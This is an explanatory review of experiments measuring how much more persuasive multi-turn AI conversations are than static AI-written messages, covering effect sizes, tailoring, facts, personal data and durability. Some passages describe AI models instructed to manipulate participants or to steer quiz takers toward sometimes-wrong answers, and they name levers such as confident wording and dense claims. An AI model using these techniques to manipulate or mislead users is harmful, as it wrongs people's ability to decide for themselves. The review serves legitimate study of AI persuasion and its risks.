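# Is Multi-Turn Conversational AI More Persuasive than Static AI-Written Messages?

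## What is the interactivity premium, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for a position in a single finished message or in a conversation. Researchers disagree on how much the conversation adds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) put the gain at 41 to 52 percent on British political issues. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain on two American political issues in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found a gain between these two for conspiracy beliefs.

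A static message is a text that a person reads once and cannot answer. In a multi-turn conversation, the person writes back and the AI replies to what they wrote, at least twice. The interactivity premium is the persuasive effect of the conversation minus that of the static message. Costello and colleagues had their AI write a single message in answer to a belief the participant had just described, but the message still counts as static because the participant could not reply to it.

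### The standard experiment

In most of the experiments, researchers recruit adults from an online panel of paid survey-takers and ask how much they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a conversation, a static message or a control group. Afterwards, everyone rates the same statement again. The persuasive effect of a format is the average second rating in its group minus the average in the control group, with a difference in the direction the AI argued for counted as positive.

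Hackenburg and colleagues ran this design on 76,977 British adults. Each person answered three questions about one political issue and explained their view in a text box. Those in the conversation groups then exchanged two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between their second ratings comes from the treatment. The first rating makes the estimate more precise because the analyst can adjust for where each person started. The control group shows how much ratings change for reasons other than persuasion. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their own conspiracy theory at 50 or higher, and people selected for a high score tend to score a little lower the next time even without any treatment. The control group chatted with an AI about firefighters, the American medical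 system, or cats and dogs, and their belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by 1.4 points. Belief in the conversation group fell by 14.6 points, so the effect of the conversation was about 13 points.

Control groups differ between studies, though. Argyle and colleagues gave theirs a message or a chat about board games. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gave its control group static information cards that favoured one side. The gap between its chat and control groups is therefore closer to an interactivity premium than to a full persuasive effect, and isn't comparable with the 13 points above.

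### Points and percentages

Write C for the persuasive effect of the conversation and S for that of the static message, both against the same control group. Then:

Premium in points = C − S

Premium as a share = (C − S) / S

The control average cancels out of the first formula because C and S both subtract it, so Hackenburg and colleagues left out the control group and compared the two treated groups directly. The second formula needs a control group because you can't calculate S without one.

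An invented example shows why the premium matters both in points and as a percentage. Suppose a static message about an obscure planning rule moves opinion by 8 points and a conversation moves it by 12. On abortion, where most people made up their minds long ago, the message moves opinion by 1 point and the conversation by 1.5. The premium is 50 percent in both cases, but it amounts to 4 points on the planning rule and half a point on abortion. The percentage is also much less reliable when the static effect is small. If the conversation's effect on abortion stayed at 1.5 points but the true static effect were 0.5 points, the premium would be 200 percent. If the static effect were 1.5 points, there would be no premium. A survey can easily be off by half a point.

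Researchers also use different denominators. Costello and colleagues report that their single message kept 79 percent of the effect of the full conversation (10.28 points against 13.11), which uses C as the denominator. With S as the denominator, the same difference is a premium of about 27 percent for the conversation, rather than a loss of 21 percent for the message.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

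To isolate the effect of being able to reply, a researcher would keep everything else the same: the model, the issue, the length of the text, the number of facts in it, how closely the text answers the person's own views, and the time the person spends on it. The model and the issue are easy to match. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, dropped the conversations with a persuasion-optimised version of GPT-4.5 because the ordinary version had written the static messages.

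Length and time are harder to match. The static messages in that study ran to 200 words, about a minute's reading, while the conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average. In the first of the two experiments by Costello and colleagues, the AI wrote an average of 1,226 words per conversation, and survey-takers would probably skim a static message that long. Cutting the conversation to 200 words would leave little room for an exchange. Facts are also hard to match because the AI chooses many of them in response to objections, and fixing the list beforehand would remove part of what makes it a conversation.

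*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an essay and a chatbot that presented the same five facts about recycling or public transport. Time still varied, since a chat could last up to 25 minutes. Afterwards, 79 percent of chatbot users said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29 percent of essay readers. In both groups, 29 percent said they were more likely to act. The study shows that matching facts is feasible, but it provides very little evidence about the size of the premium because it had 14 people per format, had no control group, and relied on participants' own judgments of how much they had changed.

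Matching a static message and a conversation on how well the text fits the person requires separating tailoring from personalization, which the literature often blurs. Tailoring means answering the beliefs and reasons that a person has stated. Personalization, also called microtargeting, means giving the AI data about the person, such as age, party or personality, to shape its arguments. In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model a participant's initial rating and written explanation and called this "personalization", but it counts as tailoring here. They added demographic and political data only in later studies. A conversation involves tailoring almost by definition, so if the static message has none, the measured premium includes the effect of tailoring. Costello and colleagues tailored their single message, so their premium covers only what the further back-and-forth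 added.

Personal data can also confound the comparison. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in all their formats, but the AI had participants' background data in the conversations and not when it wrote the generic message. Their microtargeted message is a better comparison for the conversations because the AI wrote it with the same kind of data.

Dropout can also bias the comparison, and random assignment doesn't prevent it. In the comparison by Costello and colleagues, 5.1 percent of the conversation group left before the second rating, against 0.8 percent of those who got a single message. If the people who leave are the ones who dislike being argued with, the conversation group will look easier to persuade than it was. The researchers reran the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, and the effect of the conversation fell only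 from 13.1 to 12.5 points.

How closely the conversation and the static message need to match depends on what the comparison is for. A campaign choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet needs to know the total difference in persuasion, including any effect of the conversation's extra time and facts. But a psychologist studying whether the exchange itself persuades needs to hold time and facts equal. The comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues suits the campaign's purpose much better than the psychologist's.

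### How persuasive is a single message?

Early research on AI persuasion mostly studied static messages and usually compared them with human writing. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 4,829 people and found that AI-written messages on policy issues persuaded about as well as human-written ones. In 2024, several members of the Hackenburg team reported diminishing returns to model size for single political messages.

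Later studies of conversation found a different pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion in conversation, although this pattern was not reliable among models that companies had refined with their own methods. They suggest that scale may increase persuasion more in conversation than in static messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans. The most persuasive conversations in that study lasted a median of 14 minutes.

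AI was level with people in single messages and ahead of experts in dialogue, but this difference can't be attributed to format alone because the human persuaders, models and issues also changed between those studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) has the same problem. It pooled experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, and found that the AI did slightly worse relative to people in the eight one-shot conditions than in the four interactive ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because conversation may help a human persuader as much as it helps an AI. Measuring the premium requires randomly assigning people to one format or the other on the same issue.

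### Reasons to expect a premium

The idea that discussion is more persuasive than one-way messaging is much older than chatbots. Someone in a discussion can answer objections as they come up and skip points the other person already accepts, while the writer of a leaflet has to guess what readers will object to.

A second argument from psychology is based on the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration is the mental effort a person puts into a message. People who make this effort take the central route to persuasion, weighing the arguments, asking questions and thinking of counterarguments. Others take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as how expert the source seems. Opinion changes made through the central route should be larger and last longer. Having to write a reply ought to make people think about what they have read,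 so a conversation should push them towards the central route.

Before collecting any data, Argyle and colleagues predicted how four approaches would rank in persuasiveness, but the results did not follow that order. They expected the generic message to persuade least, followed by the microtargeted message, a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case, and a six-turn "motivational interview". In this technique, borrowed from counselling, the interviewer draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of supplying new ones.

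The model allows for such a failure, since people can put effort into resisting an argument as well as into following it. Those with strong views may use every turn to defend them. The model is also partly about how long a change lasts, which a second rating taken minutes after the treatment cannot measure. A conversation could have the same effect as a message on the day but a larger effect a month later.

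In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) tested the older idea on attitudes to genetically modified food, before large language models were in wide use. One group read a control message, and another read a short statement that scientists agree the food is safe. A third group saw rebuttals of the most common objections all at once, and a fourth could choose the relevant rebuttals in a chatbot. The rebuttals improved attitudes far more than the statement about scientists did, but they found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list.

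*Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) reports that, for three of the four arguments in that experiment, the best predictor of whether chatbot users opened an argument was how negative their view on that point had been. People did, then, look for answers to their own doubts. They also spent longer on the full list than on the chatbot, and time spent statistically accounted for part of the attitude change. The extra reading time may have compensated for the list being less relevant to each person's doubts.

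Their own experiment removed that imbalance. They recruited 716 British adults who opposed COVID-19 vaccines or were neutral about them, and showed each person four question-and-answer texts of 200 to 500 words. Half the participants chose their questions, and the rest were assigned questions at random. Everyone first read the same statement about who the researchers were and why they had no stake in the matter. Across both groups, the share who said they would refuse a vaccine fell from 53 to 44 percent, and choosing the questions made no detectable difference.

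Neither experiment included a multi-turn conversation as defined above, because participants chose from prepared material and no system responded to their own words. The two studies tested the value of choosing what to read, which seems to be small when the alternative is a good set of answers. They don't show how much a system adds when it can respond to an objection that nobody prepared for. They also set a demanding standard for later work, because the plain list is much harder for a chatbot to outperform than a 200-word message.

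### Persuasion and manipulation

C and S measure how far opinions moved but not how the AI moved them. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about the goal, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

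Under these definitions, manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because the attempt disregards their ability to decide for themselves. The researchers call this process harm. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The two kinds of harm need separate measurements, so Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the AI used manipulative techniques and measured how far participants' beliefs and behaviour shifted. They called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because a shift may be due to good arguments as much as manipulative ones. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, how often the AI used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successful it was.

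## How much does conversation add when both formats are tested together?

In two direct comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation moved opinion about 3 points further than a static message. Costello and colleagues measured almost the same gap for conspiracy beliefs, but their data are also compatible with no gap. Argyle and colleagues found no reliable gap on either of their two issues. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an advantage that scales with the overall effect would be hard to detect where the AI persuaded people only a little.

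### The three main comparisons

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two comparisons in which some participants read a 200-word message and others had a conversation with an AI model. In the first, between December 2024 and January 2025, GPT-4o argued about ten British policy proposals. The researchers chose these partly because public support for each was moderate, so opinion could move either way. The second, in April and May 2025, used GPT-4.5 and a pool of 697 proposals.

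The GPT-4o message moved opinion by 6.1 points relative to the control group, and the conversation moved it 2.94 points further. The GPT-4.5 message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the conversation added 3.60. The 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of gaps that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 1.45 to 4.43 points for GPT-4o and from 2.55 to 4.65 for GPT-4.5. Both intervals are above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either gap. Dropout is also an unlikely explanation, because the gaps were still 3.09 and 3.44 points when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

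The paper reports these premiums as 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure matches the published effects, but the GPT-4o figure looks slightly low, because 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1.

Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024. They asked 1,862 Americans about immigration in one, and 1,819 about political topics and teachers' political views in school classrooms in the other. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial position, or for one side if the participant was neutral. In each experiment, just over 300 people received each of four treatments: a generic message, a microtargeted message, a six-turn argument and a six-turn motivational interview.

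Most of these treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. The two messages and the six-turn argument were roughly equally persuasive on both issues, and a single message sometimes did slightly better than a conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment, and on immigration its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was similar for a question about voting for a candidate who shared the AI's position.

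Conversation did affect one other outcome. On the schools issue, people in both chat groups became more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, while people who read a single message did not. The researchers suspect this happened because the AI often used tolerance as an argument in those chats.

Costello and colleagues compared the formats in the second of their two experiments, with 903 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-5.2 either replied with a single message or held a three-round conversation. It received the same instructions for both, except that it was told not to end the single message with a question. The conversation reduced belief by 2.82 points more than the message, with an interval from −0.06 to 5.71. The gap would be about 2.2 points if the people who dropped out had not changed their minds. Among people who initially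 thought their theory more likely true than false, 23 percent thought it more likely false after a conversation, compared with 17 percent after a message and 1.5 percent in the control group.

The single message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect, with an interval of 58 to 101 percent. This means the conversation's advantage over the static message could be anywhere from roughly zero to 72 percent. That range includes both the null result from Argyle and colleagues and the 41 to 52 percent advantage from Hackenburg and colleagues. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 4.6 points or more, so it can't show which of those two results is right.

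### What the other studies used as a static text

Several other studies compared a conversation with something to read. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Hebrew with 200 people, some of whom chatted over Telegram. *Effect of Static vs. Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of messages about bowel cancer with 915 Americans who had never been screened for it. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) involved 930 parents hesitant about the HPV vaccine.

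*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied conspiracy theories that were only days old, with 472 people recruited after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The table also includes the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues and the small study by Alavi and colleagues.

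| Study | Static text | Conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havin and colleagues | A paragraph by an AI or a person | Telegram chat with an AI or a person | Opinions shifted in every group, whatever the format |
| Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (bowel cancer screening) | An AI message personalized by age, gender and similar data | A motivational interview with an AI | Intention to take a stool test rose by about 13 points in both groups |
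| Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (HPV vaccine) | Official public health materials, not AI text | A three-minute chat with one of two chatbots | Neither chatbot did better than the materials, and the one with short, conversational replies did worse |
| Costello and colleagues (Trump) | An untailored list of the known facts | An AI arguing against the person's theory | Conversation ahead by 5.60 points |
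| Costello and colleagues (Kirk) | An untailored list of the known facts | An AI arguing against the person's theory | Conversation ahead by 6.48 points |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Information cards favouring one side | A chat with an AI, which in some groups had instructions to manipulate | Chat changed beliefs more overall, but the gap varied by subject and country |
| Alavi and colleagues | An essay | A chatbot with the same facts; a third group played a text-based game | More chatbot users than essay readers said the topic had become more important to them, but there were only 14 people per format |

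The largest gaps in points between conversation and static text come from the Trump and Kirk experiments. The static text was a list of publicly known facts that didn't answer anyone's theory. Relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, it reduced belief by only about 1.4 points in the Trump experiment and 1 point in the Kirk experiment. Conversation's advantage over the list would be over 400 percent of the list's effect in one experiment and over 600 percent in the other, mainly because the list did so little. Even so, conversation was not always clearly better. When the researchers asked whether there had been a cover-up of the Trump shooting, its lead over the list was 3.20 points, just short of statistical significance.

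In the two health trials, the static text was a serious attempt to persuade, and the chatbots had no advantage over it. Health authorities wrote the text used in the vaccine trial, so that trial is less informative about AI-written messages.

The meta-analysis published in December 2025 measured the difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders, so it can't resolve the disagreement. If conversation raised the effect of both from 6 points to 9, that difference would not change.

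### Why do the results differ?

A rough calculation, not taken from either paper, suggests that Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed an advantage for conversation as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues report. A typical effect in the American experiments was about 3 points, so the reported advantages of 41 and 52 percent would be about 1.2 and 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more, and their later analysis put the smallest detectable difference at about 1.5. They would almost certainly have seen an advantage of 3 points, which would have doubled the effect. The two sets of results therefore contradict each other if conversation adds a fixed number of points, but not necessarily if it adds a fixed percentage to the effect.

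Low power probably doesn't fully explain these results. Even a premium too small to detect reliably should have tended to put the conversations ahead, but they were behind in some of the American comparisons. Low power is a weaker explanation for the bowel cancer trial, where the two AI groups finished within about a point of each other. A 41 percent premium on an effect of 13 points would be more than 5 points. However, that trial and one of the two chat treatments in the American experiments used motivational interviewing, so conversations in which the AI argues its case directly may do better.

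The British and American conversations had almost the same number of turns, but the American ones took a few minutes at most, while the British ones averaged nine. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that longer conversations might give different results. The number of rounds alone doesn't predict how much conversation adds, since Costello and colleagues measured a gap of 2.82 points between the formats after only three rounds.

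Extra time did not help in the bowel cancer trial either. People spent about three and a half minutes longer with the chatbot than with the message and ended up with similar intentions. But everyone in that trial had to spend at least three minutes on their material, far longer than the British messages took to read. Part of conversation's advantage in the British results may come from keeping people's attention on the subject for longer, which a longer static text could also do if people read it.

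A conversation has room for more facts than a short message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. If that relationship were causal, it would take roughly ten extra claims to produce conversation's 2.94-point advantage over static messages with GPT-4o. But the conversations averaged only about five claims each (466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations), which would account for about 1.5 points even if the static messages had contained no facts. This is a rough check, because GPT-4o may well have made more claims than the average model, but it suggests that the number of facts explains only part of the advantage.

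The difference in facts was much larger in the conspiracy experiment, where the conversations contained an average of 44 claims and the single messages 19. At 0.30 points per claim, the 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points, but the gain was only 2.82. That rate comes from British politics and may not apply to conspiracy theories. The AI may also have used its best evidence in the first reply, so that later facts added less.

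For conspiracy theories, conversation had a much larger advantage over an untailored list than over a tailored message. People can believe the same conspiracy theory for quite different reasons, so a text that doesn't address a reader's own reasons may not change their belief. But this comparison across studies is loose, because the list was also not written to persuade and the theories in that study were much newer.

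Tailoring is a weaker explanation for the political results. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model information about the participant, including their stated reasons, persuasion increased by an average of 0.43 points. This was in conversations, where the model could already respond to what people wrote, so the same information might increase persuasion more in a static message. The effect would have to be several times larger to close a 3-point gap between the formats.

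The British experiments covered hundreds of proposals, many of them probably new to participants. The American ones covered two divisive issues, and the AI argued against each participant's position. These differences would help explain why even the static messages had about half the effect they had in Britain. If the extra effect of conversation is proportional to the static effect, it is also smaller in points when people are harder to persuade.

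The three main comparisons don't clearly show that newer models gain more from conversation. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4, the oldest model tested. The premium was somewhat larger for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The estimate for the newer GPT-5.2 was only 27 percent, although that experiment covered a different topic and compared conversation with a tailored message. It used a version of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so none of the three comparisons tested a model released in 2026.

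Low statistical power and the quality of the static text explain the disagreement between studies better than the age of the model or the number of turns. On political issues, conversation is probably more persuasive than a 200-word message. The evidence that it has an advantage is much weaker when the static text answers the person's reasons or holds their attention for several minutes.

### Does the premium last?

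Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their first study again after one month. In the conversations they compared with static messages, GPT-4o had moved opinion by 8.80 points, and 3.17 points (36 percent) remained. In a second set of conversations, on a wider range of issues, 3.75 of 8.99 points (42 percent) remained. They present these figures as evidence that AI conversations can change attitudes durably.

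The paper's supplement also reports the static message's effect after one month, which had fallen from 6.05 points to 3.00. The message kept about half of its effect, a larger share than the conversation did. The conversation's advantage shrank from almost 3 points to about 0.2, a statistically significant decline. Both one-month estimates are imprecise, so the conversation could still have an advantage of a point or more. But the result runs against the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts a longer-lasting effect for the conversation.

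The HPV vaccine trial also followed up both formats, and the effect of its static text, the official materials, lasted longer. Right after the chats, parents' intention to vaccinate was 7.1 to 10.3 points higher than that of parents who received no message. That effect had faded by the 15-day follow-up, while the official materials still had an effect at 45 days.

The effects of conversations about conspiracy theories seem to last longer. Costello and colleagues report that the effect in their original 2024 experiments was substantively unchanged after two months. Those experiments had no static message for comparison, and the 2026 experiment included one but measured belief only immediately afterwards. The effect of a single tailored message might last just as long, but nobody has followed one up in the same way.

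In follow-ups to the Trump and Kirk experiments, Costello and colleagues measured beliefs about later events instead of the original theories. They compared people who had talked to the debunking AI with a combined group who had either read the fact list or chatted about something unrelated, so the results don't show whether the conversation was still more effective than the list. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found on his property. People who had talked to the debunking AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would be hidden from most people. In the Kirk follow-up, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

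Argyle and colleagues ended their study immediately after the second set of questions, so the evidence on how long conversation's advantage lasts comes mainly from the first British study and the vaccine trial. Conversation had no clear lead at the last follow-up in either one.

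## What persuades inside a conversation: facts, personal data or the exchange itself?

The evidence is strongest for facts. AI persuaded people far less when researchers told it to argue without evidence, and somewhat less when they limited it to short, slow replies with fewer facts. Personal data added little in the largest experiments, and the best-known study to report a clear benefit has since had that result corrected. The effect of the exchange itself is harder to isolate, because an AI that replies several times can also present more facts.

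### How much do facts matter?

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight instructions, chosen at random for each conversation. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use a particular technique, such as telling stories or concentrating on facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for the basic instruction, a gain of 27 percent. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, respectful conversation.

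The rate of 0.30 points per extra claim comes from comparing these instructions, and those that produced more claims generally persuaded more. The number of claims per conversation, which the researchers call information density, explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the models, instructions and training methods. The 44 percent refers to differences in persuasiveness between set-ups, not to the share of opinion change that facts produced.

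The figure of 0.30 points per claim also doesn't show what adding one more fact would do, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of facts, and an instruction to use evidence probably changes the tone and structure of a reply too. Another of their results suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of facts. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift opinion most, and the chatbot sent that reply. In open-source Llama models this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest may have come from better-chosen facts or from something else in the replies.

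Costello and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by removing them. In their original 2024 experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, rated their belief, and then talked to a GPT-4 model that argued against the theory. The conversations reduced belief much more than corrections of conspiracy theories usually do, with effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. But the AI supplied evidence, appeared neutral and was polite, so any of these could have been responsible.

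The first of their two 2026 experiments changed one feature at a time, with 1,290 Americans:

| Version | People | What changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 333 | Nothing | 10.9 |
| No Facts | 129 | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument | 3.8 |
| Concise | 137 | The AI kept its replies as short as it could | 13.8 |
| Just-the-Facts | 127 | The AI had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
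| Adversarial | 131 | Participants heard that the exchange was a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt | 132 | Participants heard that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |

Only the No Facts version clearly differed from the baseline. Its real effect may be even smaller than 3.8 points, because this experiment had no control group, and belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

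The No Facts instruction ruled out reasoning as well as facts, and the AI almost never cited sources. Instead, it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims. The experiment therefore shows that evidence and argument matter in combination, but it can't show how much facts contribute without reasoning.

### Do more facts always help?

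The Concise version seems to contradict the British finding that more claims persuade more. It cut the AI's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and from 26.2 claims to 17.7. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have reduced persuasion by about 2.5 points. Instead, the shorter conversations were 2.7 points more persuasive than the baseline, although chance could easily explain a difference that small.

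The experiment was too small to give a conclusive answer. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. The plausible range for the Concise version ran from 1.5 points worse than the baseline to 6.9 points better, so a small loss is possible, but a loss of 2.5 points falls just outside the range.

A much larger cut did reduce persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while elite competitive debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made some of the AI models match the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points.

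The restricted AI was exactly as persuasive as 43 debaters who had returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI, studied which of their earlier conversations had worked, and looked up what the AI would have said in their place. Without the restriction, the AI beat them by 4.1 points.

Diminishing returns could reconcile the two experiments. The debater study found that persuasion closely followed the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 would add as much as going from 20 to 40. On that pattern, a 4.2-point loss from cutting 37 claims to 12 works out to about 2.6 points for each halving. The Concise version would then have lost about 1.5 points, which is at the very edge of the range consistent with the conspiracy data.

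Which words the AI cut may also matter. When Costello and colleagues asked the model to be brief, it mostly dropped its attempts to build rapport and kept its evidence. They suggest that choosing the right counterevidence may matter more than how much of it the model presents. This is plausible for conspiracy theories, because a believer may have only a few reasons to rebut.

### Does personal data help?

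Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short online debates with 900 Americans. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, which made four groups of 150 debates. Participants argued a randomly assigned side in three timed stages and rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after.

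People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without that access (95 percent confidence interval: 26 to 161 percent). When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 21.9 percent higher than with a human opponent, a difference that could easily be chance. Personal data didn't detectably help human debaters, who had only a few minutes to use it.

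Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81 percent increase in odds doesn't mean 81 percent more persuasion. If 20 percent of the people who debated a human ended up above a certain level of agreement, their odds would be 0.25. An 81 percent increase would raise those odds to 0.45, or 31 percent of people. Starting from 5 percent, the same increase would lead to only 9 percent. These percentages don't measure how far anyone's opinion moved.

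A simpler analysis in the same study put the difference at 0.36 steps on the five-point scale, or roughly 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But that difference is relative to debating a human. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint covering the first 820 participants, found that people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 steps away from their opponent's view. People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data moved 0.14 steps towards its view, or about 3.5 points out of 100. More than half of the 0.36-step difference therefore came from human debaters losing ground. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing out their own arguments first.

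Comparing the two GPT-4 groups tests whether personal data helped GPT-4. The journal article originally reported a significant difference between them (p = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct p-value as 0.07. GPT-4 with personal data had 48.7 percent higher odds than GPT-4 without it, but the interval runs from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher, so the benefit could be negligible or very large. The study still shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat human debaters, but it no longer shows that the data was the reason. It also can't measure the interactivity premium, because nobody read a static message.

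Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample, so they could measure small effects. They tested three methods of personalization. One added participants' stated reasons to the model's instructions, and the other two trained models on those reasons plus nine demographic and political details, such as age and party. The average gain across the three methods was 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of their studies gained more than 1 point. The benefit is real but small, and it is compatible with the corrected result from the GPT-4 debates.

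Findings on personalizing static messages are mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2023) gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and found no significant advantage for the targeted messages. In the American experiments by Argyle and colleagues, the microtargeted message did about as well as the generic one. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. Its seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total. Simchon and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to adapt political advertisements to personality traits and found a slight benefit.

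The kind of personal data used may explain part of this disagreement. Age and party are a rough guide to what someone thinks about a particular policy, and personality might be a better guide to phrasing an argument. Salvi and colleagues expected personality traits and moral values to produce stronger effects than the demographic details they used, but they didn't test this.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raises the possibility that personalization helps more in conversation than in a static message. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a small gain from personalization in conversations, which gives that idea little support.

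### What does the exchange itself add?

In the debater study, the restricted AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns, almost the same as the unrestricted AI's 6.5, and it could respond to objections just as often. It was still 4.2 points less persuasive, so keeping people talking was not the source of the AI's advantage over the debaters. But the restricted AI moved opinion by about 10 points, so conversations with short replies and only a dozen claims can be quite persuasive. It is unknown how much of that shift a static text with the same dozen claims would have achieved.

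Facts seem to matter more than warmth and rapport. Conspiracy believers changed their minds about as much when they thought they were in a debate. The Just-the-Facts version used much less rapport-building than the baseline and did no worse. Across individual conversations, belief fell more where the AI relied more on evidence and credible sources, but not where it relied more on rapport, stories or empathy. The single tailored message, which gave rapport no chance to develop, had most of the full conversation's effect.

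Another possibility is that people defer to AI because they see it as objective. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the conversation reduced belief by about 2 more points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. Even people with low trust reduced their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which the effect was similar when participants believed they were talking to a human expert.

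*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human persuaders in live chat. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Their chat partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for steering them to an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent with a human. Both kinds of chat had just over two turns per question, but Claude wrote about 70 words to the human's 14, so its advantage came with more text rather than more turns, as in the debater study.

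However, more text was not enough by itself. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 wrote about 51 words per question but had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but it suggests that set-up matters. The choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained 82 percent of the variation between studies, although the number of studies was small.

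Liu and colleagues suspected that confident wording helped. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and this statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its lead. The debater study doesn't support that explanation for political issues, because its AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce the AI's advantage.

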